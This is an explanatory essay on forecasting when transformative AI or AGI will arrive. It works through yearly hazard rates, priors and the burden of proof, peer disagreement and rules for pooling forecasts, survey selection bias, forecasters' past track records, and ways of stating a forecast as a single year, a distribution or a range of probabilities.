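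People on nearly every side of the debate can therefore doubt a forecast that gives a narrow range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates are among the earliest, gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, according to a distribution that Ord reproduces. To deny "within twenty years" as confidently, a sceptic has to identify an obstacle and show that it will probably last for decades.

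Anyone who is nearly certain of a deadline will struggle to pass the same test. A 95% chance by the end of 2030, counting from the start of 2025, requires an average yearly hazard of about 39%. Amodei therefore needed to know that no serious obstacle would delay AI by more than a few years, and the trends he relied on couldn't show that by themselves.

A distant median for AGI doesn't imply near-certainty that it isn't coming soon. Some people assume that it does, and argue that humility favours neither side because such near-certainty is as bold as being sure that AGI is coming soon. In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years. A constant yearly hazard with that median gives a 10% chance within five years, though other distributions with the same median give quite different chances.

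| Forecast with a median of 34 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same hazard every year | 10% | 33% |
| Hazard rising in proportion to time elapsed | 1.5% | 21% |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years | 0.2% | 8% |

The complaint fits only the bell curve well, because that curve puts most of its probability within a couple of decades. The argument that humility applies in both directions is right. If the hazard is constant, a forecaster whose median is five years away should still give a 25% chance that AGI takes more than ten years, and about 6% that it takes more than twenty.

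### A forecast below 1 in 10,000

Bouchard's forecast of a 1 in 10,000 chance of AGI by 2032 requires great confidence in the argument behind it. Davidson's formula with a pessimistic *p* of 1/1000 gives AGI a 0.65% chance in the seven years from 2026 to 2032. Suppose Bouchard would fall back on that figure if the argument were unsound, and that the argument, if sound, makes AGI by 2032 impossible. The forecast then leaves at most a 1.5% chance that the argument is unsound. With the official's fallback of 20%, that maximum falls to 1 in 2,000.

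The argument starts from how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind built to play the computer game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to compete with top players. Bouchard generously allows a human professional 23 years of practice, which makes people more than 2,500 times faster. More data and computing power can't close the gap, in Bouchard's view, for five reasons:

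- Ord calculated that scaling up one kind of training, reinforcement learning, by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
- AI can't yet learn from video as it learns from text.
- For many skills, such as psychotherapy, almost no recordings exist to learn from.
- Most work keeps changing, so a worker has to adapt quickly from a few examples.
- Language models generalise too weakly to go beyond their training data, and had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

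These are serious objections to the idea that scaling alone will produce AGI. They could reasonably support a forecast of 2% instead of 20%, but they don't justify 1 in 10,000. The electricity calculation covers only one way of improving AI, and METR found that recent progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute. Bouchard admits that nobody knows when researchers will solve learning from video, which is a reason for a wide forecast. Bouchard also treated the claim about novel ideas as a sign that generalisation was fundamentally missing, but that claim no longer holds, because AI systems proved theorems in 2026 that mathematicians had failed to prove. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 required the argument to have at most a 1.5% chance of being wrong, and one of its supports failed within a year.

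Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bouchard requires AGI to learn quickly from very little new data. A system that did most jobs well after slow and expensive training might satisfy Amodei's definition but not Bouchard's. Bouchard's stricter requirement justifies a lower probability, though hardly one a thousand times lower.

Bouchard repeats the mistake about distant medians by noting that AI experts and superforecasters have median dates past 2045, which makes the forecast look less like an outlier. With a constant hazard and a median 20 years away, the chance within seven years is about 22%. Even the 1% that superforecasters gave to AGI by 2030 in the 2022 tournament is a hundred times Bouchard's lower figure. Bouchard knew that other people's forecasts implied a higher number and chose to ignore them, partly to avoid following the herd. Forecasters do gain something by reaching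 their own number first. But if Bouchard then gives every other informed person's forecast a likelihood ratio of 1, no disagreement could count as evidence of a mistake.

### Who has the burden of proof

Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts AGI. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, treats this as a question about priors. When someone says her start-up will be the next Google, we doubt her even if we can't find a flaw in her plan, because almost no start-ups become Google. The burden of proof is the evidence she needs to overcome that low prior.

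Karnofsky applies this to his own view that this century has a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important in history. Humanity might have 100,000 centuries in total, which suggests a prior of 1 in 100,000. He argues that this century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and this raises his starting point to about 1 in 1,000. He still accepts a heavy burden of proof, because getting from there to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176, and getting to 30% requires about 428.

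Holden Karnofsky sees a much lighter burden of proof for forecasts of transformative AI. In 2021 he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's priors were not far below those figures. But Karnofsky thought the steady economic growth of recent generations was a reason to be especially sceptical of dates before 2036. He also pointed out that no field of experts studies the question, so no expert consensus supports or contradicts his view.

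On this account, anyone who moves away from the prior needs evidence, including the sceptic. Davidson's central *p* of 1/300 gives AGI a 1.9% chance in Bouchard's seven years. Raising that to 50% takes evidence that favours AGI by about 53 to 1. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes evidence against AGI of about 190 to 1, so Bouchard has the heavier burden. Someone who thinks AGI resembles perpetual motion will start with a much lower prior but has to defend that comparison. AGI would break no known law of physics, and several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

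### Doubting the confidence and not the date

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argue about confidence without taking opposite sides on the date. Benson-Tilsen wants to show that AGI isn't *extremely likely* to come within ten years, though he doesn't claim that it will take longer. He thinks that people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that assume it will come that soon. By his account, Demski gives about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit will exist by 2029.

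Benson-Tilsen asks why AI's continuing success at new tasks should imply that it will soon succeed at truly novel and creative ones, as the case for short timelines assumes. In his view, a powerful mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think, evolution found them through an enormous search, and human researchers have only a few. AI's success so far doesn't show that it has the rest.

Demski began by comparing GPT-1 (2018) to an elementary-school pupil in writing ability and Claude 3 Opus (2024) to a graduate student in every subject. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn mostly from what humans have written, so human level is a natural place for progress to stop. Demski agreed that this defeats the argument as he had written it.

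Demski kept his short timeline because he had other reasons for it. Companies had already found ways to train models beyond imitation, first with human ratings of their answers and later with problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers had also trained a model to the level of GPT-2 on roughly the amount of language a person learns from, which suggests that models won't always need huge amounts of data. Demski was entitled to keep his timeline because, when one argument failed, he returned to the date he would have believed without it, which was still fairly early.

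Another participant, Mateusz, objected that Demski could always suggest a fix for each shortcoming of current AI, but should expect others that nobody had noticed. Demski answered that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that AI only has to become good enough at research to help fix the rest. This is a reason to think unknown obstacles needn't prevent success, but it doesn't resolve Benson-Tilsen's doubt about speed, because it doesn't show that researchers will overcome those obstacles by 2029.

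Demski also admitted that his view was unstable. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. Suppose the first conversation left him at 10% for arrival by 2029 and the second left him at 50%. If he already knows both sets of arguments and expects to talk with one of the two next week, with equal chances, he should say 30% today. The rules of probability require his present credence to equal the average of the credences he expects to hold later. Benson-Tilsen had told him to "argue or update", but Demski could also move partway towards a view he couldn't refute.

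### Experts who were wrong in both directions

People on each side of these arguments have favourite stories about experts. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew, which took far more energy than they gave back. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a different process, a chain reaction, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two. He searched for five years without finding an element that would do this. Then chemists in Berlin split uranium, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

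Szilard later recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Fermi was less confident than Szilard but did not claim that Szilard was wrong, and he went on to do the experiments. Rutherford's mistake was to apply an argument about known reactions to unknown ones.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. An official at the time could have used Davidson's formula, which gives about a 6% chance over those twenty years if *p* is 1/300. If he had also given Simon's argument a 10% chance of being sound, read Simon as 95% sure, and kept the 6% in case the argument was unsound, his forecast would have been 15%. That forecast would have taken Simon seriously and still justified betting against him.

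In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but that was only part of what he was forecasting. Radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, and hospitals change slowly.

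We can't learn from these stories how often confident experts are wrong, because people chose them for the experts' mistakes. People rarely collect examples of physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion, or engineers who correctly said that a bridge would stand. Suppose experts make 1,000 confident forecasts. A writer could easily find three memorable failures whether 100 or 500 of those forecasts failed, so her list gives the reader almost no evidence about which number is right.

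A fairer test starts with forecasts written down before anyone knew the outcome. Daring Fireball's author did this by putting Amodei's coding forecast in his calendar a year ahead, although he picked it because he expected it to fail.

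## Combining many forecasters and judging their track records

Suppose the official asks three people how likely transformative AI is to arrive within five years, and they say 5%, 20% and 80%. He trusts them about equally. All three know the field and have heard one another's arguments, so he can't expect another meeting to bring their estimates closer together. He needs one number to plan with, and he wants to know how well groups like this have forecast in the past.

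### Whether to split the difference

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally likely to answer it correctly. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal-weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Setting aside their calculations, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

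Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, and one person says 30% while her peer says 70%. On the equal-weight view, they should both move to 50%, even though she read the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks she is entitled to stay closer to 30%. He accepts that her peer's opinion is also some evidence, and that enough independent peers could outweigh her own reading.

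Kelly is probably right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to apply because the person at 70% also believes she read the evidence correctly. The official can't check the three forecasts himself, so equal weights are a sensible default for him. An adviser who finds a definite error in one of them, such as counting the growth of computing power twice, can give that forecast less weight.

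Peers are also harder to identify in AI forecasting than at a restaurant. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about a contested question usually disagree about many related ones. The forecasters at 5% and 80% probably also disagree about what benchmarks measure and how much AI speeds up research. If they set those disagreements aside, they have little left to judge each other's reliability by.

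Some disagreement arises simply because panelists don't all have the same information, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, notes in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One panelist may never have seen a statement that another treats as decisive. The official should therefore ask for reasons before pooling any numbers.

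In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He says a narrow range leaves very little chance that some of your peers see things more clearly than you do, although that happens half the time. He thinks a reasonable approach is to mix the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

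*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A mixture of all their forecasts is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own (the square root of 1/0.49). Ord's argument supports that extra width only if the people in the mixture are peers. Adding badly informed forecasters would also widen the mixture, but his argument wouldn't justify it.

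### Three ways to pool 5%, 20% and 80%

The simplest rule is to take the average, which is 35%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1/19, 1/4 and 4. The cube root of their product is 0.375, and odds of 0.375 correspond to a probability of 27%. A third rule is to take the median, which is 20%.

The average makes sense when the official thinks one of the three has the right picture of AI but can't tell which. He gives each picture a one-third chance and adds up the weighted forecasts, just as the formula for model error combines a model with a fallback. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense when he thinks all three are reading the same evidence with some random error. It amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so equal errors in opposite directions on that scale cancel out.

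The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3 and move to 14%, 43% and 92%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 53%, and the official gets the same 53% if he pools first and then updates the result. With the average, he gets 50% if they update first and 62% if he pools first. The 62% is correct if he thought that one of the three was right, because the forecaster at 80% had given the new evidence a higher probability than the others did and should now get more than a third of the weight.

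| Forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 80% | 35% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 80% | 33% | 4% | 20% |
| 5%, 20%, 99% | 41% | 52% | 20% |
| 5%, 20%, and five people at 80% | 61% | 59% | 80% |

The second row replaces the 5% with a forecast as low as Bouchard's. That one extreme forecast lowers the geometric mean to 4%, and a forecast of exactly zero would lower it to zero. The average barely changes, but it is too sensitive to high forecasts. One person who is nearly certain that AI is coming keeps it above 33%, whatever the other two believe.

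Disagreements about AI timelines are mostly about which view of AI development is right. Averaging forecasts is better suited to random error than to disagreements of this kind.

The median is a good choice when a few people in a large group answer carelessly. Murphy and colleagues use it for most questions because research on pooling has found it does well in many settings. They switch to the average when forecasters divide 100% among several scenarios, since the scenarios' medians may not add up to 100%.

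### What shared evidence does to a pool

Ordinary pooling stays too close to the starting probability when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters all start at 10% and each ends at 30%. Every rule above gives 30%, which is correct if they all relied on the same evidence. But if each found a separate piece of evidence, the official should combine all three. Moving from 10% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of 3.9, and three independent ratios of that size would take him from 10% to 86%.

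The last row of the table shows the reverse problem. If four colleagues of the forecaster who said 80% read the same report and repeat her number, the average rises from 35% to 61% and the geometric mean from 27% to 59%, although their forecasts add no new evidence. The official can avoid this by asking what each forecast is based on and counting these five as one forecast.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the people using them have seen the same events. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they consider the signal stronger because the methods are independent. Although the methods differ, the people using them have all watched the same AI models being released, so their agreement is better evidence that those releases were impressive than that AGI is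 close.

A larger pool isn't always better either. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting systems with ten professional human forecasters. The ten best systems together scored 0.26 points below the professionals, a gap that chance could easily produce, while all 274 systems together scored 12.08 points below. Leaving out weak forecasters helped a great deal, but the organisers could identify them only because the questions had resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to other kinds. Questions about transformative AI are not standard, so the skill may not extend to them.

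### Who answers the survey

Pooling forecasts can't correct for differences between the experts who answer a survey and those who don't. Suppose half of all AI experts give transformative AI a 40% chance within five years and the other half give it 10%, so the true average is 25%. If the first half are three times as likely to respond, the survey average will be 32.5%. Surveying more experts would reduce the random error but not this 7.5-point bias.

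Murphy and colleagues took more care than most over who was in their sample. They invited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, choosing those whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. But only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on their full list had completed a survey. The researchers reweighted the answers so that respondents matched the original target group on observable characteristics, and the main conclusions didn't change. This is reassuring, but reweighting can't help if, among people with the same job and seniority, those who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to reply.

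According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), some forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for earlier dates because people who have thought about timelines for a long time tend to expect AI sooner. These people may have learned something, but people who already expect AI soon also have more reason to spend years thinking about it. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

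### Early predictions and the first contests

Agreement among forecasters can be weak evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s, and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If forecasters say "about twenty years" in every decade, another forecast of twenty years is almost no evidence about the date.

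Later organisers asked narrower questions that they could score. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in*. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was about 50%. Their forecast for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also too low, by about ten points. But progress was slower than they had expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attacks.

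### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four months. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions. They seem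 to have expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI, so their better AI forecasts don't show that they understood AI better.

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Yet the median did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success makes the trend a good starting point, though it is only weak evidence that trends will hold during a transition.

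Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with views on long-run risk, so an official who gave more weight to the accurate forecasters would end up with much the same view of the risks by 2100.

The tournament's AGI forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. The experts' 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists by 2030 is the median forecast of only five AI specialists, according to Hadshar's figures. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers to that question by 42% but tripled the spread among the specialists, though in a group of five, one person changing their mind could cause such an increase.

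Many participants also gave inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, or by 2072. The two extra years can't explain the difference. Pooling removes some random error, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers a person believes.

### Forecasts for 2025

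A later survey had more favourable results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 self-selected people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
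| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. This fits the Epoch AI article's point that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they imply for the economy.

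The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many forecasters extended growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Even unusually enthusiastic forecasters didn't expect companies to pay so much for AI so soon. Extending a trend can therefore produce forecasts that are too low as well as too high.

### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these seven problems in 2000, offering $1 million for each, and mathematicians had since solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

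AI solved two of the problems within about fourteen months of the survey. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, two months before the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said he hadn't seen it coming at all.

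The panel's median was too low for the early dates, but the experts had disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The proofs favour someone who said 50% over someone who said 10% by 5 to 1. Many of the sceptics had relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or argued that current AI could only recombine known techniques. Many of the optimists had relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, and apparently about the problem, but a rival company solved it first.

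Some of the low figures for 2027 reflected the Clay Institute's rules, which require a published solution, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as "no" because of those rules, his 2% will earn an excellent score even though AI had solved the problems by then.

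International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. In its 4 December statement, *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*, the institute calls the announcement an event of enormous historic importance but sees value in an unhurried evaluation. The panel's question, however, doesn't mention the prize and requires only credible reports from the institute that someone has found a solution. The official should score the panel twice, once by the formal result and once by what AI did, because only the second score matters to his decision.

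The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced another early test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

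The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. METR's 50% time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that pace the 80% time horizon would have passed 6 hours by December. The median expert also expected AI to reach 8 hours in 2030, but at the faster pace, starting from METR's May result, it would have done so by about the end of October 2026. As in the tournament, extending the trend would have been a better starting point than the experts' median.

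For AGI, the median expert's answers imply a 20% chance by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, multiplied by a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 if it does). Superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates, with a median of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts, putting a different AI milestone in 2060 when the experts put it in 2046.

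### Whether to correct for past underestimates

Given these records, the official is tempted to move every forecast of AI progress earlier. He could do this by assigning a probability to the hypothesis that the panel's forecasts are too late. Suppose the panel's waiting times are twice as long as they should be, which is roughly the error in its time-horizon forecast. Its 20% probability for 2039, 13 years after the survey, should then be replaced with the probability it gave for 26 years after the survey, about 42%. If the official thinks there is a one-third chance that the panel is this slow about AGI, his forecast for 2039 is ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 42%, or about 27%.

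The one-third figure is a judgement, and there are good reasons not to make it much larger. Nearly all the missed benchmarks reflect the same progress in language models, so they aren't separate mistakes. The forecasts for 2025 show no consistent bias on benchmarks. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on old errors may repeat one they have already made. Panelists who took part in both the first and eighth waves raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

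Making no correction would be equally wrong. The panel made its time-horizon forecast in 2026, after the tournament's errors were known, and still underestimated the pace of progress. The mathematics results matter more than another benchmark result would, because many sceptics had named original mathematics as something current AI couldn't do.

The size of the correction should depend on the question. For next year's score on a benchmark, the official can give the recent trend more weight than the panel's median. For AGI he should correct less, since nobody has shown that people who underestimate test scores also overestimate how long AI will take to do most jobs. He should correct even less for the doubling of technological progress, because that also depends on laboratories, factories and regulators. The tournament's climate forecasts were too optimistic about technologies that had to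 be built at scale.

He shouldn't apply any of this to the adviser's 30%. She based it on computing power and current measurements of coding speed, not on the panel's dates, so raising it would correct for a mistake she may not have made.

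## Stating the forecast: one number, a distribution or a range of probabilities

The adviser's 30% applies to one deadline, five years away. The official may prefer to ask when transformative AI will arrive, and most people would answer with a single year. The adviser could instead spread her probability over the years when it might arrive, or give a range of probabilities for each deadline. Some critics would tell her not to give numbers.

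### Why "four years" is a poor summary

Toby Ord's Forethought essay shows how much a single-year forecast leaves out. He reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

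Someone could shorten Kokotajlo's forecast to "four years", the distance to its median, and Ord thinks almost everyone would hear that as "between three and five years". But Kokotajlo put only 23% of his probability between the end of 2028 and his median, and about 10% on dates more than 25 years away. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later ones. On his forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

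Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He imagines a policymaker summing up such a forecast as "no idea when", perhaps next year or six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside even that range. He prefers this summary to "four years", though he admits that it undersells the forecast. It undersells it a lot, because someone with no idea could put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1% or at 90%, while Ord puts it at about 20%.

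Ord also suspects that people with similar distributions often sound as if they disagree. One says the world could change within a few years and another says that ten to twenty years is more likely, but Ord believes both claims.

A named year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Ord observes that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, and according to Ord many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

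A distribution also needs a date and a list of assumptions. The one Ord reproduces is already out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Checking the yearly hazards

In June 2026 Scott Alexander published his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The figures rise in neat steps, but the official can learn more by turning them into yearly hazards. If *P*₁ is the probability by one date and *P*₂ the probability by another date *t* years later, the average yearly hazard between the two is

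1 − ((1 − *P*₂)/(1 − *P*₁))^(1/*t*).

The fraction is the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by the second date if it hadn't arrived by the first. In the table, each of Alexander's dates means the end of that year.

| Period | Chance of arrival if not before | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2027 | 25% | 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 33% | 6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 50% | 6% |

On this reading, AGI is about three times as likely to arrive in a given year before 2028 as in a given year afterwards. Alexander's footnote to the 2027 figure doesn't specify whether he meant the start or the end of the year. If he meant the start, the drop is even steeper, because a 25% chance in about six months is equivalent to a 44% chance in a year.

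A falling hazard can be reasonable. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, which could slow progress. He may also be dividing his belief between two views. Giving 18% to a view on which AGI is certain to arrive before 2028, and 82% to one with a steady 6% hazard, would produce almost exactly his published figures. The official could then ask whether he holds the first view.

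His text suggests that he doesn't. His "modal scenario", the one he considers most likely, is AGI in 2031. But his figures give nearly 17 percentage points a year before 2028 and fewer than 4 a year on average from 2028 to 2034. Perhaps he meant a typical story rather than the most likely year. If he does expect the risk to peak around 2031, 10% by the end of 2027 would fit better, because the three hazards would then be about 7%, 8% and 6%.

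The two published distributions in Ord's essay pass this check more easily. Kokotajlo's hazard was roughly 11% a year for the rest of the current presidential term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after. Ord's is about 3% a year for three years, then 6% a year until 2038 and under 2% a year after that. Both men expect the pace to increase and would conclude from a long wait that AI is harder than it looked.

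The official can do the same with forecasts made in words. Zvi Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He added that if nobody slowed development, he would find it surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Suppose these phrases mean a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of no arrival by the end of 2028. His hazard for 2028, the chance of arrival that year if it hasn't happened before, would then be 64%, which would mean he expects the hazard to rise steeply. The official would have to confirm those numbers with him, because another reader could take "surprising but not shocking" to mean 10% or 30%.

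In another footnote, Alexander says his dates assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. Yet he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause while people can still stop AI. Some of those pauses would come after AGI, but the others would delay it, so his unconditional dates must be later than the ones he published.

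### A set of probabilities in place of one

A wide distribution over dates can still give a precise probability for each date. Ord's median commits him to a 50% chance by 2038, and a critic could ask why he didn't say 40% or 60%. An imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of credences. Each member of the set obeys the rules of probability and fits the evidence, and the person considers one event more likely than another only if every member gives it a higher probability.

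The philosopher James Joyce defends using sets of probabilities, arguing that a person's beliefs should be no more definite than her evidence. Suppose she knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of another. She might give heads a probability of 50% for both, but she has strong evidence for that number only with the first coin. For the second, Joyce thinks she should keep every probability that her evidence doesn't rule out.

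The adviser's position is closer to the second coin. Her 30% depends on a 40% chance of model error and a fallback credence of 9%, and she can't show that either number is right. If she kept her trend model's 44% but raised the chance of model error to 60% and cut the fallback to 1.3%, she would get 18%. With a 20% chance of model error and a fallback of 25%, she would get 40%. She could defend any of these inputs, so a range of 18% to 40% describes her evidence better than 30% alone, though she can still rule out 1% and 90%.

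Other forecasters' numbers are unsteady too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update compared their own medians with the group's, then withdrew part of the comparison after looking at the numbers again, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Adam Elga argues that credences should be sharp, meaning that each should be a single number rather than a range. He accepts that evidence can be hard to interpret, as when a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. But he objects that people with a range of credences can make choices that no single credence would justify.

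Suppose someone offers the adviser's colleague two bets in quick succession, and she knows in advance that she will be offered both. Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. For a person with a single credence *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. The first is positive when *p* is below 60% and the second when *p* is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will want at least one of the bets. But if the colleague's credences range from 30% to 70%, each bet has a positive average value at some of them and a negative one at others. Her credences therefore don't rule out refusing both bets and missing a guaranteed $5.

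She could avoid this by adopting a rule to consider all the offers together. Elga replies that her attitude to Bet B would then depend on whether she had refused Bet A, although refusing it changes neither the evidence about AGI nor what Bet B pays. This is a good objection to basing decisions on a range alone. But it doesn't show that the evidence supports 30% any better than 33%, and the adviser is reporting evidence rather than choosing bets. She can give the range as what the evidence supports and 30% as the number she would bet on.

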